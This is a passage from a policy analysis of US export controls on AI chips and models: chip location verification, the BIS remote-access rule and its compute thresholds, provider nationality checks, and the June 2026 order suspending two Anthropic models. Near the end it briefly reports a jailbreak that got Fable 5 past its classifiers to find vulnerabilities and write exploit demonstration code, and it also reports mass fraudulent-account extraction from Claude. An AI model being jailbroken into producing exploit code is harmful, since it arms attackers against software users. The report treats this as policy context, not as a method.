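By early December 2026 the act was close to passing but not yet law. In July, Chow (2026) reported a move to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was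 the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defense package within days. The act's final wording could still differ from the June text.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would cost the government $12 million through 2031. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that companies would spend less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

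### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers. It collects IP addresses and time stamps from the machines, according to the investor site Parameter, and can't switch a chip off remotely. Nvidia has also said it is developing location checks based on the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell generation. Both are voluntary and a smuggler wouldn't sign up, so the tools would help regulators only if an export license or sales contract required customers to use them.

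The industry's main public objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster said in November that Nvidia's technical staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

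Other evidence supports Foster. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources, Google's parent company uses something similar to locate its own AI chips. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. Scher and Thiergart also rated the method as highly feasible, though they expected it to take two to four years and to be fairly imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald later estimated that about one year would be enough.

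The association has a better argument about scale. A demonstration on a few chips with a cooperative owner doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm. If regulators checked a million chips every day and ordinary network faults made one check in a thousand fail, they would have 1,000 false alarms a day to sort through. BIS is short of staff and uses outdated technology. The June text would give companies a reasonable time to repair a failed check before reporting it. That would remove many of these alarms but also give smugglers more time.

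Nvidia has objected on security grounds under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that the act explicitly forbids these features, which overstates the June text. Under that text, nothing may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, physical changes to a chip, or anything that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Commerce therefore couldn't cite the act as a reason to demand a kill switch, but the act doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building one. A new firmware function also gives attackers one more thing to examine, and the act would have Commerce study whether the stronger methods introduce vulnerabilities.

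Foreign customers may care more about who monitors their chips than about how the monitoring works. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. A European hospital or bank might also be uneasy if an American company's servers regularly contacted the machines that process its data.

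However, the landmark's message contains only a random number, not prompts, and it reveals the chip's location only roughly unless the landmark is very close. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself. The chip could then prove that it was "in an allowable area" without revealing exactly where. That would suit the Lyon hospital, which only needs to know that the chip is in the EU.

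Some data centers have no internet connection, often because they do military or other secret work, so landmarks can't contact chips there. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that their owners could choose audits instead. The method also can't track a chip until it is installed, so a shipment could disappear between the factory and the data center without missing a check.

Under the June text, a chip found in a forbidden country would also keep working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a license to operate and that license would be verified before the chip could connect. Even that bill would restrict the chip and its owner more than remote users, since a licensed GPU in Johor can pass every location check while a customer in Shenzhen uses it over the internet.

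## Export controls on remotely accessed computing power

Until November 2026, American export rules mostly allowed a company in Shenzhen to rent Nvidia chips in Johor that it couldn't buy, because BIS had written the rules to control shipments. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* calls the gap simple, but BIS has had to close it with a law about moving goods.

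### From the chip's destination to the buyer's headquarters

The headquarters requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17, 2023, and made the controls depend on the buyer's home country as well as the chip's destination. The regulation gives the example of a cloud or server provider headquartered in China that operates abroad.

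A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a license to install H100s in a data center in Johor, but a Malaysian cloud company could install them there without one and rent them to the Chinese company.

Even the headquarters rule was uncertain for a while. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new system, and exporters later asked whether the older requirement had disappeared too. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, that the requirement had applied all along. The guidance also told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice," they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips.

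### Why renting was not an export

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) recounts that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to export regulations. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item, such as hardware, software or technical know-how, and someone who rents a chip remotely receives only the results of a calculation, which are not an item. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners use on an American server, as long as they can't download it.

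BIS began to qualify this position before November. In May 2025 it warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for a Chinese-headquartered customer with weapons or military intelligence purposes. A January 2026 rule went further (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips below a certain performance level. In return, buyers have to screen their remote users, and license applicants have to list remote users with ties to certain countries. BIS could require this because it attached the conditions to the chip's license, and the November rule relies on the same method.

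### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until January 19, 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence," or "SI," for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The access can be direct or indirect, and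 the data center can be anywhere. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

The restriction applies to data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), an early report, incorrectly described it as applying to data centers in those countries.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller ignores obvious facts or deliberately avoids learning them. If a server maker sells 50 racks to a new company in Johor whose only announced tenant is a Shenzhen AI developer, it can't claim ignorance just because the buyer left the "end customer" box blank on a form. If the tenant is instead a Singapore firm owned by a Beijing parent through two holding companies, a careful seller might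 miss the Chinese ownership. BIS therefore requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

An operator can also need a license because it changes how it uses its chips. For example, a Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve local banks needs a license when it later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies even if the company that now possesses the chips had no part in the original sale. The law firm adds that the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component doesn't apply.

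Operators that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS is short of staff. Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions."

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that picks the next video on a social network or the next product in an online shop. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same security threat. This helps Chinese-owned retailers and social media companies with customers around the world. But the same GPUs can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. The exemption therefore depends on what software is running, which someone outside the data center can't see.

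A separate provision restores a control by destination. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any customer there, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The table shows how the provisions combine for new chips.

| Operator and site | To serve local customers | To serve a large Chinese customer |
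|---|---|---|
| French company in Marseille | No license | License |
| Malaysian company in Johor | License | License |
| American company in Johor | No license, with reporting | License |
| Chinese company in Johor | License, since 2023 | License |
| American company in Virginia | No license | Apparently no license |

The last row follows from BIS's use of export law. A chip that Nvidia delivers to Virginia hasn't left the country, so there is no export, and a later change of customer isn't a transfer within a foreign country. BIS describes its concern as computing power "located in foreign data centers." Other American restrictions, such as sanctions, could still apply to a customer in Virginia. But if a router moves a Chinese company's work from Johor to Virginia, this rule appears to stop applying, although the user and the work are the same.

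### A license for the chip, not the service

The regulations already define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's "end use or end user," so a transfer can happen even if the chips stay where they are. When the Malaysian operator signs the Shenzhen customer, the chips have a new end use, and BIS requires a license for that change without declaring that cloud service is an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the older position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it.

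This reasoning is convincing for new shipments. Export law has long let the government refuse a sale because of what the buyer intends to do, including providing computing power to a Chinese developer. The reasoning is less convincing for chips that an operator installed years ago, when BIS's published opinions allowed it to rent them to anyone. The 90-day provision comes close to requiring a license for the service itself, since an operator may need one to continue what it was already doing. BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports, which it can impose without deciding whether the rental was a transfer.

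In the rule, BIS also takes positions on whether past arrangements of this kind were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable." An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could now worry about old contracts as well as current ones. It would have trouble getting a court to decide the question in advance, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's rules from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency. The act also let BIS skip the usual public comments before the rule took effect. A judge may first consider the question in a prosecution or penalty case against a company that has already stopped receiving chips.

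Exporters will send their questions about the rule to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose staff will have to explain distinctions that other departments drafted. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

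### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A volume of computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP. Total processing performance measures how fast a chip can calculate at its theoretical peak, adjusted for the precision of the numbers:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so the calculation from a data sheet is trillions of operations per second times the number of bits.

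Nvidia's H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. This is close to the figure implied by Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates the AI Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or about 15,800 each.

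Nvidia's newer GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, each capable of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is 40,000 TPP per GPU and 2,880,000 per rack.

| Hardware | TPP | Number needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| GB200 rack with 72 GPUs | 2,880,000 | 4.2 |

Four of the newer racks fall just below the threshold, and a fifth exceeds it. The 95 older servers would draw a little under one megawatt, excluding networking and cooling. Analysts can find a cluster of 20,000 chips in satellite images, but only the operator's records show a customer's one-megawatt share of it.

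The threshold is modest for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections. That cluster had 2.7 times the threshold's computing power and took about two months, so a customer at the threshold would have needed about five months. Such a customer would need more than a year to reach the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations if the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed.

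That much computing power goes further for inference. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models were among the most popular in the world, it used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or about 28.7 million TPP, to generate 168 billion tokens. A customer at the threshold, running similar models equally efficiently, could generate about 70 billion tokens a day, enough for 70 million discharge letters of a thousand tokens each. Almost no ordinary business needs that much. The rule would cover a large Chinese chatbot running abroad but not the Chinese equivalent of the Lyon vendor.

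However, any number in such a rule will quickly become outdated. If engineers find more efficient ways to run models, the same four racks will produce more text next year, but their TPP will stay the same because it measures only the hardware.

### Counting linked data centers together

Suppose a Shenzhen customer runs a chatbot at a Singapore cloud company's sites in Johor, Singapore and Jakarta. The customer has access to 300 H100s at each site, or about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold. The three sites together provide 14.2 million TPP.

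The rule counts the total if the sites are "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities connected by a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Dynamic routing balances workloads, so an operator doesn't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's requests over several sites. Smoother routing strengthens the argument that the sites are one system.

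Unlike a data residency promise, the threshold depends on how much computing power a customer gets from the whole network, so moving a request from Johor to Jakarta does not change the total. The total changes only if a request moves outside the counted network, so it matters whether sites in the United States are counted. If a linked site in Virginia counts, it could push an operator's foreign sites over the threshold, even though the chips in Virginia need no license themselves.

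It is arguable whether the definition covers ordinary inference. An operator that keeps the same model weights at three sites may not copy any customer's data between them. If the word "and" means that a network has to do all three things, the operator could claim that its sites share work without replicating data. BIS would probably answer that the copied weights are data. The provision's purpose supports BIS, since a rule against splitting a cluster should cover a network that serves one chatbot from three sites.

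Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. This makes the total easy to count, but it gives up some of the savings from sharing machines, which are worth having at a few hundred chips.

### Measuring use that changes by the minute

Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed, but a customer of a model service buys an amount of computation. Converting between the two is easy when someone rents 1,000 GPUs for a year. It is harder under dynamic routing, because the customer's share of the hardware rises and falls throughout the day.

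A Shenzhen app might use 1,000 H100s for two hours every evening, 400 for another ten hours and 100 for the remaining twelve, for a daily average of 300.

| Way of measuring | H100s | TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest moment | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Average over a day | 300 | 4.7 million | No |
| Most the contract allows, say 2,000 | 2,000 | 31.7 million | Yes |

The rule refers to "access" to computing power, which favors measuring a customer's contract limit or peak use over average use. Either of the first two would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can read a contract and an operator can set a cap in advance. But many customers never approach their contract limits, so a strict reading would make operators seek licenses for computing power that nobody uses.

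Shared machines complicate this further. If a GPU processes 32 requests at once and eight come from the Shenzhen app, the app could be counted as using the whole chip or a quarter of it. Providers avoid this problem in billing by charging for tokens. They could convert tokens into chip time using their own measurements, but two honest providers would get different results for the same customer.

It is also unclear whether the operator must count each Chinese customer's use separately or add them all together. The rule's background section refers to access for "an entity," while its summary refers to "companies." Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would have 1.6 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million together, and the operator would need a license only if their use is combined. For a regional cloud company with many Chinese clients, this may be the most costly ambiguity in the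 text, and commenters will probably raise it with BIS.

An operator that knew how to count usage toward the limit could use its router to comply. Routers already track load, so they could keep a running total for covered customers and hold back new requests as the total neared the limit. The operator would also have to know each customer's ultimate parent company, which can't be determined from routing.

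### Whether an API answer counts as computing power

When the Shenzhen company rents a server, it controls the chips and chooses what to run, but when it calls a model through an API, it receives only the model's answers. Section 744.24 covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a company, and it isn't obvious that selling answers counts as providing computing power.

The word "for" supports reading the rule to include APIs, because a data center that runs a model at a customer's request is computing for that customer, even if the customer never sees the machine. The rule also covers "indirect" access. BIS writes that it wants to limit computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, which includes inference. The exemption for recommender systems is weak evidence for the same reading. Those systems spend much of their time answering requests,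 so an exemption would matter less if the rule covered only training. But companies also train recommenders on GPUs, so BIS would have had some reason to exempt them either way.

However, according to the rule's summary, the aim is to stop companies from using American chips "to train" advanced models, and an API customer can't train a competing model on the provider's chips. The customer can collect the answers and train a model on them elsewhere, a practice called distillation, but a limit on TPP is a poor way to prevent this because distillation depends on which answers the customer collects. The older BIS position on hosted software also supports the provider. If using a program on an American server isn't an export, a company could reasonably expect that asking a model a question isn't one either.

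The better reading is probably that API inference can count, because the words "for" and "running" are hard to explain otherwise. At 70 billion tokens a day, the question concerns very few customers. It could affect intermediaries more than end users. A marketplace that sends requests from thousands of Chinese apps to a few hosts abroad might reach 12,000,000 TPP even though each of its customers uses only a handful of chips. Unless the hosts asked for more information, they would know only the marketplace's name.

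### How much Chinese companies rent

Public estimates come mostly from individual deals and suggest that the largest customers far exceed the threshold. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips belonged to an Indonesian telecommunications company and filled 32 racks. Their combined TPP was about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit. In 2026 the newspaper described a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian cloud company. Their combined TPP would be more than 100 times the limit.

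Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips involving Megaspeed, a company that American policymakers are examining. If each GPU cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 300,000 GPUs. However, this is a poor estimate of how many GPUs Chinese customers rented, because some of the chips may have gone to China and others may have served customers from elsewhere.

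Planned chips may also come online late or not at all, because financing can fall through and a data center may wait a year for electricity. Outsiders can't tell from a contract's size whether the customer trains models, serves a chatbot or ranks videos, and ranking videos would be exempt. BIS should learn much more from the license applications that existing operators file before February 17 than outsiders can learn from the press, but it will have the same partial information about operators that don't apply.

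### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over items, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend that power to the use of an item over a network. BIS could then require a license for renting out chips remotely, without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

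How much the act would change depends on which cloud services it covers. The industry distinguishes three layers.

| Layer | What the customer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Machines on which it can run anything | Renting a server with eight H100s |
| Platform | Managed tools for running models and programs | Customizing a model on a cloud service |
| Software | A finished application | A program that drafts discharge letters |

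A model API falls somewhere between platform and software. The House bill defines remote access broadly, as use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. On its face, this could cover every layer, because someone typing into a chatbot is using a GPU elsewhere. A version limited to infrastructure would cover the Johor rentals but not API inference. The House and Senate must agree on one scope before the bill can become law, and that choice matters more to inference providers than any other part of the bill.

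Under the broad version, Congress would authorize controls that BIS might never impose. BIS would still have to write rules and set thresholds, and supporters can fairly say that a future rule for software services would go through that process. A provider that answers millions of prompts a day might still prefer that BIS not have the power, since the November rule took effect three days after the public could first read it.

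The act would also cover chips inside the United States, because it doesn't require an item to leave the country. That would end the odd situation where a Chinese company's work needs a license in Johor but apparently not in Virginia. It would settle the dispute over BIS's authority too, at least for future rentals.

### The case for and against controlling rentals

Supporters of controls on remote access argue that if the United States won't sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company might do with it, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chip for the same work. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among the uses it fears, and none of them requires physical access to the chip.

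A serious argument for allowing some rentals is that a cloud provider can quickly end a customer's access, whereas a company that buys a chip keeps it. The provider also sees how much the customer uses, and sometimes for what purpose. Rental abroad may therefore give Washington more influence than a sale to China, which BIS began to permit for some chips in January. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve rentals with conditions, but it won't be clear whether BIS will do so until it publishes some decisions.

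Cloud companies worry about the work of checking customers and about losing sales. They have to trace the ownership of customers who may not want it known, and they bear the risk of mistakes. Chinese customers who can't rent Nvidia chips may turn to Huawei's. That threat is limited for now because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more power for the same work, but it grows over time, since each large customer that switches gives Huawei revenue and experience.

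The five added countries bear costs unrelated to their own conduct toward any particular customer. According to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), several data center stocks in Malaysia fell immediately, with shares of MN Holdings down as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that projects dependent on Chinese demand are the most exposed, in an industry that already faced doubts about its financing and returns.

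Malaysia can also point out that since July 2025 it has required companies to give notice before sending American AI chips onward. The new rule favors American companies inside Malaysia because BIS can inspect and punish them more easily. Amazon could equip a data hall in Johor without a license while a Malaysian competitor waits for one, which the competitor will see as a commercial advantage for Amazon. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

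Those threats may do more to encourage compliance than the licensing text. BIS can't see how a cloud company in Johor divides its GPUs among customers, and the company's own records are the only direct evidence of who used how much. But any operator needs new chips every couple of years, and most of the best ones contain American technology. A company that BIS cuts off can keep serving its Shenzhen tenant on the machines it has, but its other customers leave for providers with newer ones. An operator with a single Chinese tenant and no plans to expand has much less to lose.

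The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights, although Commerce had already restricted two Anthropic models by letter. A small company in Shenzhen that only wants answers from an American model will use far fewer than 758 chips. Whether it gets those answers depends mostly on the developer, which decides which countries to serve and how closely to check customers' locations.

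## Restricting a model by the user's location or nationality

A developer that doesn't want to serve a company in Shenzhen first has to identify it. The developer sees an account, a means of payment and an internet connection, which are indirect evidence of where its users are and even weaker evidence of their nationality.

Rules based on location and nationality can also give different results for the same person. Suppose a French doctor spends a year at a Boston hospital on a temporary visa. A rule limiting an American model to users in the United States would let the doctor use it, but a rule barring foreign nationals would not.

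### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | Result for the French doctor in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | American |
| Payment card | Country of the bank that issued the card | Probably American |
| Phone number | That the user can receive a message at a number with a certain country code | Could be either |
| Passport | Nationality | French |
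| Company ownership | Who controls the customer's business | American, because the hospital holds the account |

Commercial databases are good at matching network addresses to countries. MaxMind, a large supplier, has advertised about 99.8 percent accuracy at the country level. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would still place about 200,000 of them in the wrong country.

Larger errors arise when a user's traffic enters the internet far from the user. An employee in Lyon whose company sends all its traffic through Virginia appears to be in the United States. Anyone can get the same effect by subscribing to a virtual private network. In 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The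 Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while searches for tools that get around such blocks rose. The block seems to have stopped determined users for only a couple of days.

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, so a provider can learn the bank's country with little error. But foreign residents open local bank accounts, and free users never enter a card. A code sent by text message proves that someone controls a phone number at that moment, but people keep their numbers when they move abroad, and some businesses rent numbers out. The large AI companies don't seem to publish how often their checks place a user in the wrong country.

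Identity documents are the strongest evidence, although an ordinary American driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, because states also issue them to foreign residents. Online checks usually compare the document's photo with a new one of the user. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products on 3,991 people in 2024. One product that performed evenly across demographic groups still rejected about 10.5 percent of genuine users. At that rate, a check of ten million eligible customers would turn away about a million on the first attempt.

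The provider would also hold millions of passport copies. PixelMind AI (2026) quotes a revision of Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company collect "an image of your government-issued identity document." The site's suggestion that Anthropic planned to readmit American users this way during the June dispute is speculation.

Ownership is difficult to check because many company registers name a firm's directors but not the people or companies that ultimately control it. American companies have not had to report their owners to the US Treasury since March 2025. A provider therefore depends on commercial databases and on what the customer declares.

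### Supported countries and barred owners

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of countries where customers may use their models, and all three leave out mainland China. Such a list has little effect until the company blocks traffic. OpenAI's list already excluded China in June 2024, when the company told developers there that it would cut off their API access from July 9. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, said its eligible customers in China could keep using models hosted outside China. A customer refused by one seller may therefore get the same model from another.

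In September 2025 Anthropic barred organizations controlled by companies from unsupported countries, wherever they operate, including those more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. It was the first large American AI company to announce such a policy. OpenAI's and Google's country lists were then based on where the service was used, so a Singapore company with a Beijing parent could qualify for OpenAI's services but not Anthropic's.

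A firm can be barred even if a restricted company's indirect stake in it is below 50 percent. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 percent, below the limit. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the broader test of control would still bar the Singapore firm.

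Anthropic has published some evidence of how well its restrictions work. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary user could match. Anthropic's checks on individual users had let these accounts in, and it found them later by looking for patterns across accounts. Its figures exclude any accounts it didn't detect.

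### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

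At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

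Read literally, the wording covered both people and places. The French doctor in Boston is a foreign person, and an American doctor working in Lyon is at a foreign destination. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening but kept its other models available.

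Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly reopened access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organizations regained access to the model, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

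A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the requirement for both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing future models. Commerce can impose the requirement again if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

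| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | A small group of security partners | The general public |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | About 100 approved US organizations | No customers |
| July 1 | The approved organizations, while talks on adding others continued | The general public, worldwide |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

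The first letter included no reasons, so most of the government's case comes from officials' statements elsewhere. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account. By Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was a reluctant last resort. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

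At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said the order hadn't gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one.

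Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that recalling a product over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every company the same way. It also objected to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

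Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, though the company designed and ran them itself. They are weaker evidence about future jailbreaks, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and a broader bypass of Fable's safeguards could give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Officials therefore had reason to worry more about a bypass in this model than about an identical one in Haiku. That argument would support a published standard for all models of similar ability, which Commerce didn't have.

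The pressure led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A company under the same pressure could have made that change without anyone checking a user's nationality.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." Blocking foreign network addresses would have been quick, but it wouldn't have satisfied the order, because more than ten million people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would have kept access. It would also have cut off several million Americans living abroad.

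Many users never log in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists other routes to the models, including API calls, tools that companies build for their own staff, and software agents. In the Lyon example, the American vendor's server sends the prompt to Amazon's service. Anthropic would see an American customer, or only Amazon, and only the hospital in that chain has any reason to know the doctor's nationality.

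Passport checks could eventually have restored access for some users, but they take minutes per person and couldn't have been ready for hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the order's burden visible to American customers. Even so, a company facing criminal penalties had good reason not to experiment with partial blocks.

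Routing controls would not have brought Anthropic any closer to compliance either, even if an administrator had blocked every foreign region and an auditor had proved where every request ran. If Anthropic had kept both models in Virginia, the order would still have covered the French doctor's prompts, whether the doctor was in Boston or Lyon. Copying the weights to Frankfurt would have required a separate license, but keeping them in the United States did not make it lawful to serve foreign users.

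The order had failed as a way of separating foreigners from Americans by the first evening, but it was easy to enforce as a shutdown. BIS had to write to only one company, which had American offices and executives and could switch the models off centrally. Anyone with an account could confirm the shutdown by calling the model and getting an error. If Anthropic had tried to block only foreigners, Commerce could have detected a mistake only by finding a foreigner who had got through.

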